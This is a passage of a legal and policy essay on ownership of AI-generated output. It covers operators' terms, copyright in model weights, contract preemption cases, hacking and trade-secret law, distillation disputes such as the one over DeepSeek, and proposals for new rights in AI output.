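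Suno's position is less clear. One of its help pages tells paying customers that they are "considered the owner" of their songs, but another, *Do I own the copyrights to songs I made?*, says that even users with commercial rights "generally are not considered the owner", because Suno generated the output. Suno announced changes to its ownership rules after it settled a lawsuit with Warner Music in November 2025, according to Music In Africa's *Suno adjusts AI music ownership terms after Warner Music partnership*. The settlement also brought licensed models and limits on downloads. Terms.Law's *Suno AI Music Rights* reports that since September 2026 Suno has assigned its rights to paying subscribers but allowed commercial use only of eligible downloads.

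### What the words "if any" give away

A quitclaim deed transfers whatever interest the signer has in a house, without any promise that they have one. OpenAI and Anthropic assign outputs in much the same way, so the customer gets nothing from the assignment if the company had no rights to give. Suno's September 2026 terms have the same effect because they assign rights in "any Output owned by Suno", according to ConductAtlas' *Suno Terms of Service*.

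PCAM's *They Didn't Own the Music Used to Create the Platform*, published by an organisation of composers, calls Suno's assignment "legally meaningless in practice". That is nearly right for the United States, but slightly overstated. An operator that has assigned its rights can hardly sue the customer later for copying the output. The assignment also transfers any right that another country recognises. If a British court decided that the operator had made the necessary arrangements for a song, the customer would get the copyright through the assignment.

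The café owner has no contract with the operator. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make the business customer the owner of the output, and the customer here is the software firm that built the poster app. She receives only what the firm's own terms pass on to her, so if they include no assignment, any right that started with the operator would stay with the firm.

Suno claims rights in songs made by free users, but it cannot retain a right it never had. In the United States, nobody owns the copyright in a song generated from a one-line prompt. In the United Kingdom, the recording may belong to the person who made the arrangements for it. That could well be the free user, in which case Suno would need the user to transfer the right. If a free user sold a song against Suno's terms, Suno could claim breach of contract but probably not copyright infringement. A stranger who copied the song from the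 user's social media page would not have breached any contract with Suno.

### Whether copyright protects the weights

An operator could control rivals much more firmly if it held copyright in the model's weights, because a rival that copied them would infringe. Lee and colleagues thought that careful selection of data or deliberate tuning might give a developer some copyright in a model. Henderson and Lemley are more sceptical. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but the training process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Henderson and Lemley think this gives engineers no more control over the weights than a prompter has over a picture, and possibly less. They add that weights are functional. US copyright excludes procedures, processes and methods of operation, and the weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

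One objection to denying copyright in model weights is that American courts have protected object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, since the early 1980s, although hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler produces object code by translating a program that people wrote, whereas nobody wrote an earlier version of the weights. This is a good answer on authorship, but the argument that weights are functional is less decisive on its own, since ordinary programs are functional too and copyright still protects the way their authors wrote them.

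Operators could try to claim copyright in the weights through the training data instead. But they own little of that data and usually collect and filter it automatically. Taking everything available on the internet involves no creative selection, and a copyright in the dataset would not obviously extend to a model trained on it.

Henderson and Lemley also consider a trick in which an operator writes its own text and makes the model memorise it, so that anyone who copied the weights would also copy a work the operator owned. The Munich court that found song lyrics fixed in OpenAI's models might accept this argument. But the operator would be adopting the argument that authors use against it, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that any operator would take that risk.

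Copyright in the software that runs a model gives operators little control, because the software is fairly simple and users can usually load the same weights with someone else's program.

Whether model weights are protected by copyright matters to companies that publish them, because a conventional open-source licence depends on copyright. Someone who breaks the licence's conditions loses permission to copy the work and becomes an infringer. If the weights have no copyright, the company has no permission to withdraw and can enforce its terms only as a contract with people who agreed to them. Others often re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, so people who download those copies may never have agreed to the original terms.

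In 2023 Meta sent takedown requests to remove unofficial copies of its Llama model from GitHub, the code-hosting site. According to Henderson and Lemley, it gave up as copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests. Meta's licence for Llama 2 banned using the model's outputs to improve other language models. With Llama 3.1, Meta dropped that ban and instead required developers to put "Llama" at the start of a derived model's name.

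### From phone listings to song lyrics

Operators therefore rely mainly on contract. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid customers to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Midjourney bars customers from using its service to develop competing products. Anthropic bans the development of competing products, "including to develop or train" any AI model. That clause could be read to cover every model or only competing ones, so it is unclear whether a student may use Claude's answers to train a program that sorts recipes.

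The operator must first show that the other side agreed to its terms. American courts usually enforce terms that a user has to accept by clicking, and often enforce those that a sign-in page displays clearly. They rarely enforce terms that a site merely posts somewhere. When Meta sued Bright Data, an Israeli data-collection company, a judge found in January 2024 that Meta's terms did not cover Bright Data's scraping of public pages without logging in. Some chatbots can be used without an account, which weakens their operators' claims that users agreed.

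Even if a contract is valid, federal copyright law may preempt, or displace, a claim to enforce it. Contract law is state law, and Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts state-law rights that are "equivalent" to copyright. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024) explains that courts look for an "extra element" that makes a claim qualitatively different from an infringement claim, and that they disagree about whether a contractual promise is enough.

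The best precedent for operators is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD sold telephone listings on CD-ROM under terms that restricted commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and put the listings online. Copyright did not protect the listings, as *Feist* had established, but the Seventh Circuit enforced the terms. It reasoned that a simple two-party contract is not equivalent to copyright, because copyright also binds strangers. An operator could argue that a customer can likewise promise not to use a chatbot's answers in certain ways, even if nobody owns them.

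The Second Circuit took a narrower view in 2022. Genius, a website whose users transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions and showing them in search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of service. The court held that copyright law preempted the claim because Genius was trying to control the copying of the text. Henderson and Lemley consider Genius's claim almost the same as an operator's attempt to stop a rival from training on its outputs.

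### *X Corp. v. Bright Data*

In May 2024, Judge William Alsup, who later ruled on Anthropic's use of books, gave operators more to worry about in a case involving Bright Data, which had collected and sold public posts from the social network X. X's terms prohibited scraping, but its users owned the copyright in their posts and had given X only a non-exclusive licence.

Alsup asked whether X's claims would obstruct the purposes of the Copyright Act, a test called conflict preemption, and found that they would. X was trying to exclude others from posts that its users had let it share with the world. A blanket ban on copying would have left no room for fair use. X was also claiming control over material that Congress had left free, such as user names and counts of likes. Alsup thought X was setting up a private copyright system through "a massive regime of adhesive terms", meaning standard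 terms that users cannot negotiate.

Henderson and Lemley think all of this applies to the bans on training. The operator tells its customers that they own the output, then restricts how they use it. The ban overrides the fair use argument that operators make for their own training. It also controls text and pictures that copyright deliberately leaves unprotected. Davis Polk's *Recent District Court decision casts doubt on terms of use* says the ruling could matter a great deal to any company trying to stop others from scraping its data for AI training, including websites that want to keep AI companies out.

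A single trial judge decided *Bright Data*, however, and other judges need not follow the ruling. A law firm writing on JD Supra questions how copyright law can preempt claims about things outside its scope, such as likes and user names. An operator could raise the same objection about text that no human wrote. No court had decided the point when Henderson and Lemley wrote. They argue that Congress wanted to stop states from protecting works that fail to qualify for copyright, including unoriginal ones, and they expect courts to treat machine-made text the same way.

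In *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, the law professor Guy Rub praises Alsup's approach but notes that it let the judge avoid a series of Ninth Circuit cases that had refused to preempt contract claims under Section 301. Those cases favour operators in California, where many are based and whose law OpenAI and Midjourney choose in their terms. Operators can also cite *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), in which a federal appeals court enforced a licence that banned reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works).

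X wanted to restrict posts that anyone could read, whereas a chatbot usually writes its answer for one customer, who has often accepted the terms to get it. That arrangement looks closer to the bargain in *ProCD* than to the scraping in *Bright Data*. Alsup distinguished standard terms from a contract negotiated at arm's length between two sophisticated parties. An operator could probably enforce a ban on training rival models against a large company that signed such a negotiated contract, but its chances are much less certain against millions of people who clicked "accept".

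In the European Union, however, the Ryanair ruling meant that the airline was freer to restrict copying by contract because it had no database right.

Even a court that rejects preemption may object to the ban itself. Courts are warier of a company that requires customers to promise not to compete than of one that refuses to deal with them. Henderson and Lemley point out that California generally voids agreements not to compete, although the state's Supreme Court held in 2020 that restraints between businesses are void only if they are unreasonable. An operator could defend a narrow ban as reasonable because customers can still compete in any way that does not use its model's answers.

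Henderson and Lemley are more hopeful about terms that target harm, such as bans on impersonating real people. A judge could find that these terms address something other than copying. Operators can also sometimes enforce their terms without going to court. In January 2024, OpenAI closed a developer's account after a group supporting the presidential candidate Dean Phillips used OpenAI's technology to build a chatbot that imitated him. An operator can close an account without owning a copyright and with little legal argument, but this stops the customer only until he regains access some other way.

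### Hacking laws and trade secrets

Operators might also turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which covers people who exceed their authorised access to a computer. Companies once used it against customers who broke a website's terms. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police sergeant who looked up a number plate for money. He was allowed to use the database, so his improper purpose did not make the search a crime under the Act. By the same reasoning, a paying customer who trains a model on the answers does not violate the Act.

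The operator has a stronger claim if it has shut the customer out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable under the Act because it kept using Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. A rival that opens accounts under false names after a ban would be in a similar position. Some scholars argue that tricking a model into ignoring its safety training could also count as unauthorised access, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that asking a question cleverly amounts to hacking.

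A company that overloads an operator's servers may commit a trespass. California's courts require harm to the computers, not just to the owner's business. Alsup rejected X's first version of this claim but let an amended one proceed in November 2024, after X alleged that scraping had caused server failures. An operator whose service slowed down under millions of automated requests might bring the same claim. It would not help against a rival that spread its requests out.

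Trade secret law protects weights that operators keep private, and it does not require an author. A hacker who stole the weights from a company's servers would be liable whether or not copyright covers them. But the law allows people to learn a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly, and a rival that asks a model questions and examines the answers can claim to be doing this. An operator could argue that its terms prohibit reverse engineering, but Henderson and Lemley expect preemption problems if standard terms could override a freedom that trade secret law guarantees.

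### Distillation and DeepSeek

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer sends the stronger model many prompts, records the answers and trains a new model to produce similar ones. Suppose that after the words "the leaves turned", the stronger model gives "red" a probability of 70%, "gold" 20% and "brown" 10%. A developer who could see these probabilities would learn them from a single request. A developer who sees only the finished text gets one word per request, and after 100 requests the estimate for "red" could still easily be off by five percentage points. In practice, developers compensate by collecting answers to many different prompts. Bans on automated extraction, which both OpenAI and Anthropic include in their consumer terms, therefore matter almost as much as the bans on competing models.

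Distillation is often ordinary, as when companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Stanford researchers built a small model called Alpaca from Meta's Llama weights and answers from one of OpenAI's models.

The dispute became international in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Henderson and Lemley recount that OpenAI and the Trump administration were among those who accused DeepSeek of "IP theft" because R1's answers resembled those of OpenAI's o1. Melissa Holyoak, a US Federal Trade Commissioner, said that DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on AI outputs in violation of OpenAI's policies.

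"Theft" is a doubtful word for this if nobody owns the answers. If OpenAI sued DeepSeek in California, it would have no copyright claim, so it would have to prove breach of contract and link the accounts that made the requests to DeepSeek. Its claim would be stronger if DeepSeek had used fake identities, because a complaint about deception differs from a complaint about copying. OpenAI generally sends disputes with consumer users to arbitration, but it reserves the right to ask a court to stop "unauthorized use or abuse" of its services. It would then have to overcome the preemption defence and prove how much money it had lost, which is hard to calculate when the rival might have reached similar results by other means. An American judgment would also be hard to enforce against a company with most of its assets in China.

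A developer could avoid most of OpenAI's contractual restrictions by getting the chatbot's answers from somebody else. People post chatbot conversations online, and researchers publish large collections of them. A developer who downloads such a collection has made no promise to OpenAI. OpenAI might be able to sue the person who made the collection, or show that the two had acted together, but its terms do not bind people just because they have the text. If OpenAI owned copyright in the answers, it could sue over any later copy, though it would have to defeat the developer's fair use defence.

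Henderson and Lemley, writing in 2025, knew of no operator that had sued to enforce its restrictions on use. They suggest that operators are reluctant because a court ruling that enforced their terms would also strengthen the clauses forbidding AI training that websites increasingly add. YouTube, which Google owns, had not sued the companies reported to be scraping its videos, perhaps because Google's own business depends on copying from the web.

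Terms may still have some effect without a lawsuit. Corporate customers avoid expensive disputes even when they expect to win, and Henderson and Lemley say they have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms. One Google researcher reportedly resigned over claims that the company had trained on ChatGPT's data. Google denied the claims, and he later returned. Henderson and Lemley worry that the threats mostly deter people who follow rules, including researchers who test models for safety problems.

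### When the operator writes the prompt

Operators also use their own models to write software. The engineer who prompts the model works for the operator, so no customer has a rival claim. The operator's terms do not prevent it from claiming the output, but it can still own only what the law recognises.

In the United States, the company owns whatever its engineer authored, under the rule for works made for hire. If she typed "write a program that backs up these files every hour" and accepted the result, she probably authored nothing, like the customer in *S.O.S. v. Payday*. If she designed the program's structure and rewrote parts of the code, the company owns those contributions.

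The Copyright Office registers only what people contributed, as it did with *Zarya of the Dawn*, so a company would get uneven protection for its software. Suppose a program has 100,000 lines, of which the model wrote 90,000 from brief requests, and engineers wrote the other 10,000 and designed the overall arrangement. A competitor that copied the whole program would probably infringe, because it would take the engineers' work as well, but one that copied a single file of 2,000 model-written lines probably would not. The company would also need records of who wrote what. Version-control logs show which engineer submitted a change but don't necessarily show whether she or the model wrote it.

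The company has a stronger position in the United Kingdom as long as the rule on computer-generated works remains in force, because its own staff made the arrangements for the code. Tencent's win in its case over a copied stock market report suggests that a Chinese court might also recognise the claim of a company whose team prepared the system and controlled its task.

Many companies do not need copyright in code they never publish, because trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. This protection applies whether an engineer or a model wrote the code. Employees and contractors also sign confidentiality agreements, which are much harder to challenge than the terms on a website.

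A leak can end the code's secrecy, and a stranger who finds the code online may not be bound by any contract. The company would then need copyright to have it removed, as Meta tried to do with Llama, and someone who received a takedown notice could reply that the model had written the file. The same problem affects code the company publishes on purpose. If it releases model-written software under a licence that requires others to share their improvements, a competitor may be able to use the software without sharing its own.

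## Would a new right for operators do more good than harm?

Legislatures could give operators the rights that contracts and existing copyright law do not. The D.C. Circuit left open whether the US Constitution requires a human author, and Ukraine has already created a right outside copyright. A legislature starting afresh could give the rights in the fox poster to the operator or the café owner, create a new right that lasts only a few years, or leave the poster in the public domain.

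The usual economic reason for copyright is that a novel takes years to write but only minutes to copy, so without protection a copier could undercut the novelist and fewer people would write novels. Protection also raises prices for readers and limits what later writers can borrow. A new right in AI output is therefore worth having only if it leads people to make or publish things they otherwise would not, and if the benefit of those things outweighs the harm of restricting everyone else.

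### The case for operators

Nearly all the cost of the fox went into the model. The café owner spent a minute on her prompt, but the operator had already paid for data, engineers and computing. Rivals can take some of the value of that investment through distillation. The operator's terms do not bind a developer who gets a chatbot's answers from somebody else, but a property right would. This is a better argument for a new right than the claim that operators need copyright to sell posters, because subscription fees do not make up for what rivals take through distillation.

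Operator ownership would also be simple. Anyone who wants to buy exclusive rights in a generated picture in the United States has to find out how much a person contributed to it, and the records may be gone. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub told the U.S. Copyright Office that uncertainty about protection makes works created with AI tools less viable commercially and will slow adoption of the tools. Ryan Abbott, the lawyer who represented Stephen Thaler, proposed a legal presumption that the owner of an AI system is the author of its output. Under that rule, a film studio that wanted a generated background would know whom to ask for a licence, and an AI company could afford to pursue copiers where the café owner could not.

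Finally, if the operator owned the picture, there would be someone to hold responsible for it. If the poster copies an illustrator's fox, the illustrator may not find it worthwhile to sue a café. It seems fair that a company with the exclusive right to profit from a picture should also pay for any harm the picture causes.

The last argument is the easiest to answer, because a legislature can impose responsibility without granting ownership. The Munich court held OpenAI liable for reproducing song lyrics in which OpenAI claimed no rights. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark the systems' outputs as artificial in a machine-readable form. This duty does not depend on who owns the outputs.

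The licensing argument assumes that somebody has to own the picture. If nobody does, the studio needs no licence for its background, although it also cannot stop a competitor from using the same one. Distillation is a real problem for operators, but a right in every output would be a broad remedy, covering a student who posts a chatbot's essay online as well as a rival developer. A legislature could instead prohibit the harmful conduct itself, such as collecting millions of answers through false accounts.

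### Whether operators need the incentive

The U.S. Copyright Office found in January 2025 that nobody had made the case for protection beyond existing law. It said developers already have patents, software copyright, trade secrets, investors' money and the advantage of reaching the market first, and it took the rapid growth of AI as a sign that these were enough. The AI company Hugging Face told the Office that the hope of copyright in outputs drives "very little to no innovation" in the field. An association of intellectual property lawyers observed that companies had built and sold these systems without clear legal protection for the outputs, and that both the companies and their customers were still interested.

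Operators might still have invested even more with a new right, but they have shown little enthusiasm for one. OpenAI does not claim copyright in outputs, and Google argued to the Copyright Office that AI systems need no incentive to create.

The low cost of each output also weakens the case for a new right. A business that copies a $500 illustration saves $500, but if a model can make a comparable picture for five cents, copying saves only five cents. The law professor Xiyin Tang and her colleagues therefore argued to the Copyright Office that producers of AI-generated works can compete with copiers even without legal protection. Their argument is weaker for an output that takes a great deal of computing, or that someone picked from thousands of failures, but the customer usually pays for the computing and the failures and so has a better claim to an incentive than the operator.

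The UK government used similar reasoning when it proposed to repeal its rule on computer-generated works. Such works were difficult and expensive to make when Parliament passed the rule in 1988, but they are now cheap. The government added that the United States and China attract more AI investment than the United Kingdom, although neither has an equivalent rule. This comparison is crude, since both countries have much larger economies, but it suggests that the rule is not important to investors. Both sides gave the government estimates of the economic effects of repeal, which it found speculative.

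Some respondents to the consultation opposed repeal. About a third of all respondents said how it would affect their own organisation, and 41% of those expected some harm. The most common complaint in their written answers was that repeal would cause confusion and that reform would be better. These answers, from people who might use the rule, do little to support a right for operators.

A few commenters warned the Copyright Office that the United States would fall behind countries with stronger protection for AI outputs. The Office replied that no clear gap between countries had emerged. A majority of EU member states said in 2024 that AI outputs needed no new protection, and the Chinese courts that have protected images made with prompts gave the rights to the person who used the model.

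### Billions of claims

Suppose, for illustration, that one operator's model produces 10 million images a day. If the operator owned them all, it would acquire 3.65 billion claims a year. According to its *Facts at a Glance*, the U.S. Copyright Office registered 415,780 works in the 2025 fiscal year, including 79,712 works of visual art. The operator would exceed the Office's annual total in about an hour, and over a year it would acquire about 46,000 images for every work of visual art registered.

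The comparison exaggerates the difference, because copyright does not depend on registration and people own the rights in enormous numbers of photographs that they never register. But those rights are spread among everyone who owns a camera, while the operator's images would all belong to one company. The number of claims in force at any time would also depend on how long the right lasted:

| Length of the right | Claims in force at 10 million images a day |
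|---|---|
| 3 years | 11 billion |
| 25 years (Ukraine's separate right) | 91 billion |
| 50 years (the UK rule) | 183 billion |
| 95 years (published US works made for hire) | 347 billion |

The operator would know almost nothing about these images. None of its employees has seen the café owner's fox, so none could judge whether it was worth licensing or whether another picture copied it. The practical way to enforce so many rights would be to use software that searches the web for similar pictures and sends demands for payment.

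Some of those demands would go to people who had copied nothing. An illustrator who draws a fox with a double bass by hand could produce a picture much like one of the operator's billions of images. That would not be infringement, but if the operator kept its images in a public gallery, it could argue that she had access to them and must have copied one. Statutory damages start at $750 for a registered work, so many people would pay a few hundred dollars rather than hire a lawyer.

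*ARTificial* (2024), an essay in the Yale Law Journal, argues that copyright enforcement favours the wealthy, because lawsuits are expensive, slow and unpredictable for individual artists. It concludes that stronger copyright is unlikely to help artists against AI companies. That argument is even stronger when the companies own the copyright in what their models produce.

An operator could also deliberately fill a field with generated works. If an image costs one cent to make, $1 million buys 100 million of them, enough to show 500 animals playing 200 instruments in 1,000 poses each. Anyone could still use the idea of a musical fox, but an artist would find it harder to draw one that did not resemble something in the collection.

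Operators have commercial reasons not to enforce their rights aggressively, because a company that sued people over posters would soon lose customers. But companies fail, and their creditors sell what they own. A company with no customers to lose could then buy several billion copyrights and make money by sending demand letters.

### Two cafés with the same fox

A model can give two people nearly the same picture. Suppose that 200 people each make a poster by typing the same line into the poster app, and that any two of the posters have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being almost identical. The 200 posters form 19,900 pairs, so about two pairs would nearly match. One pair might be the café owner's poster and one for a café in another town, both showing a fox in a green waistcoat.

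If the operator owns both posters, the cafés have no dispute with each other, since both have its permission. If the café owner wants to be the only one with this fox, she could buy an exclusive licence, but she would then be paying the operator to stop its own model from giving others a similar poster. The operator would have to compare every later poster with hers and block any that were too close.

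If prompters own what they generate, each café owns its poster, because neither copied the other. Either could sue a third café that copied its poster, but the third café might reply that the app had given it the same fox. The operator's logs of prompts, seeds and times could show whether that was true, so both sides would depend on a company that has no stake in the case and may have deleted the records.

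If a new short right resembled the British right in sound recordings and covered only the particular file, both cafés could hold it without conflict. Ukraine's law requires an object to differ from existing similar ones, so under that rule the second café might get nothing. A stricter law might let the first café block the second, but then everyone would have to search billions of images, most of them on other people's private accounts, before printing anything.

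If the fox is in the public domain, both cafés can print it and neither can stop the other. Trade mark law might still protect what matters most to the café owner's business. If she used the fox as her sign until customers associated it with her café, she could stop a nearby competitor from using it in a way that confuses them. *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024) lists trade mark law among the alternatives to copyright that scholars have proposed for AI output.

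Duplicate outputs make a right hard to enforce, and they show that it would be worth little except against exact copying. IP Stars, a guide to intellectual property lawyers, published a stronger argument, that duplicates are a reason to refuse copyright altogether because a user cannot claim to be the author of an output that someone else can recreate at any time. This goes too far, because two photographers standing at the same spot can take almost the same picture, and each owns the one they took.

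### Prices, wages and royalties

The clearest evidence that protection is worth money concerns freelance artists. *Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) cites research by Li and colleagues, who found that prices for AI-generated art projects on major freelancing platforms fell by about 32% after a US district court declared such art uncopyrightable. It makes sense for clients to pay less for a logo that anyone may copy. But the lower prices do not show whether artists made fewer pictures, or whether clients who wanted exclusive rights hired people to draw instead. The losses also fell on the people who use AI tools, not directly on the companies that supply them.

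At the top of the market, "Machine Hallucinations" sold for more than $270,000 at Christie's in New York in 2025, in the first sale devoted to AI art at a major auction house. *AI and the visual arts* (Wang and Turner Lee, 2025) contrasts such prices with the lack of copyright protection. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because a collector who buys a painting does not normally get the copyright either.

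Yang and Zhang built a mathematical model of how protection affects artists and AI companies over two periods. In the model, the most skilled people make work themselves, those in the middle use AI, and the least skilled make nothing. If skill runs from 0 to 100, the dividing lines might be at 30 and 70. Stronger protection for AI output makes using AI more profitable, so someone at 72 who used to draw by hand may switch to prompting.

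In Yang and Zhang's model, stronger protection for AI output does little harm if the AI company already has plenty of training data. Artists always gain from it, while consumers may lose because they pay more, or gain because they get more and better work. If training data is scarce, the company needs new human work to improve its model, and stronger protection reduces the supply. Letting the company train on that work for free then helps AI development and society as a whole if protection for AI output is weak, but harms both if it is strong. An operator that wants free training data and strong rights in its output is therefore asking for a combination that does harm when data is scarce.

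Yang and Zhang's model is simplified, with one AI company and an AI that only human work can improve. They report that their main results hold as long as human work is more useful for this than AI output, but distillation shows that a stronger AI model's answers can be very useful for training a weaker one. Their model also gives the rights to the people who use the AI. An operator can still profit from copyright in AI output without owning any, because protection makes its tool more valuable to users.

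The U.S. Copyright Office worries most about human authors. Universal Music told it that an estimated 170 million AI-generated tracks threatened to dilute musicians' royalties. In a separate filing, law professors including Pamela Samuelson cautioned that generative AI's effects on employment were hard to predict. Denying copyright has not prevented a flood of AI content. IP Stars reports that by 2025 most newly published web articles were AI-written.

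Granting operators copyright in AI-generated songs could still leave musicians worse off. In the United States, streaming services pay certain song royalties into a common pool, which the Mechanical Licensing Collective divides among the songs' owners. The Copyright Office says that songs without a human author do not qualify. Suppose the pool holds $1 million, and human songs have 80 million streams and AI-generated songs 20 million. Under the current rule, human songwriters share the whole $1 million. If AI-generated songs had copyright and counted equally, human songwriters would get $800,000, and an operator that owned its model's songs would collect the rest.

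### Rights for prompters

Giving rights to prompters would avoid the worst concentration of ownership, since millions of people would each hold a few. Freelancers could again sell exclusive rights. Samuelson's argument that owners have a reason to circulate what they own would also apply to a record label that pays to promote a generated song.

Prompters might not keep the rights for long, however. Operators are willing to assign outputs to users partly because the legal rights in them are worth so little. If a one-line prompt produced a valuable copyright, an operator could change its terms to claim the copyright or a share of the income. Suno already claims the songs that people make on free accounts. A legislature that wanted prompters to benefit would also have to limit such terms.

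Elmahjub would protect a person's edits, arrangements and additions to AI output and leave the rest in the public domain. He rejects full copyright as an incentive to refine and edit the output because it would let someone who made minor changes control a large amount of machine-made material. Protecting only the person's contributions still gives people a reason to edit, but it does not help a label that promotes a song it did not change.

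### A right that lasts a few years

A short right might help that label without restricting use of the song for decades. Some respondents to the British consultation suggested protecting AI output for two to ten years, to reflect how little effort it takes to make. Some wanted the right to work like the one in sound recordings. In the United States, the advocacy group Public Knowledge suggested that a new right could come with quicker and cheaper registration. Other proposals follow the EU's database right and reward substantial investment.

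A short right could also encourage people to be honest about using AI. Wang and Turner Lee note that the Copyright Office cannot reliably tell which parts of a work came from AI, and that applicants who admit to using it risk losing protection for those parts. They propose a new category of copyright for works that people and AI make together. If applicants who disclosed their use of AI received three years of protection instead of none, they would have less reason to hide it, though they would still have some, because ordinary copyright lasts for decades.

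Whether the right did more good than harm would depend on its details. A right that arose automatically would give the operator in the illustration 11 billion claims even with a three-year term. A right that required publication would exclude most outputs, which nobody publishes. If one image in 1,000 qualified, that would be 3.65 million a year. A registration fee of $50 would reduce the number much further, since registering all 3.65 billion images would cost $182.5 billion a year. The right should also go to whoever publishes the output, because the publisher takes the risk of promoting it. An operator would then qualify only for works it published itself.

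Most commenters who discussed a new right with the Copyright Office opposed it. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, warned that such rights can quickly become obsolete, citing a 1984 US law that protects the layouts of computer chips. The Office rejected the idea because existing incentives seemed sufficient and more protection might hurt human authors. The concern about authors applies less to a narrow right for published works, but the point about incentives applies fully, since nobody has shown that labels or publishers are holding back AI-generated works for lack of protection. If such evidence appears, a legislature could add a short-term right then, which would be much easier than taking one away from companies that had come to rely on it.

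### Leaving outputs free

People who work with AI can still get copyright protection even if the AI's output is in the public domain. In April 2026, Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office, announced that the office had issued more than 6,000 registrations for works that include AI-generated material, according to *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* (Schliep, 2026). These registrations cover only the human contributions.

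IP Stars argues that contracts already meet the remaining need, since users get their rights in AI outputs mainly from the operators' terms, and people have kept using AI in their projects without copyright. This is largely true between an operator and its customers, but the terms do not bind anyone else. A business that needs to stop everyone from copying a picture therefore still has to hire an artist or make substantial changes itself. That is inconvenient for the business, but it also keeps some paid work for human artists.

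The European Parliament took the same side on 10 March 2026 in a non-binding resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. It insisted that fully AI-generated content that does not meet the usual criteria should remain without copyright, and that the law should make its public domain status clear. The Parliament feared that cheap imitations of human work would drive creators away and lower the quality of what people find online. The European Commission, which would have to propose any change to EU law, replied that it was preparing a review of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, but did not respond to the request about the public domain.
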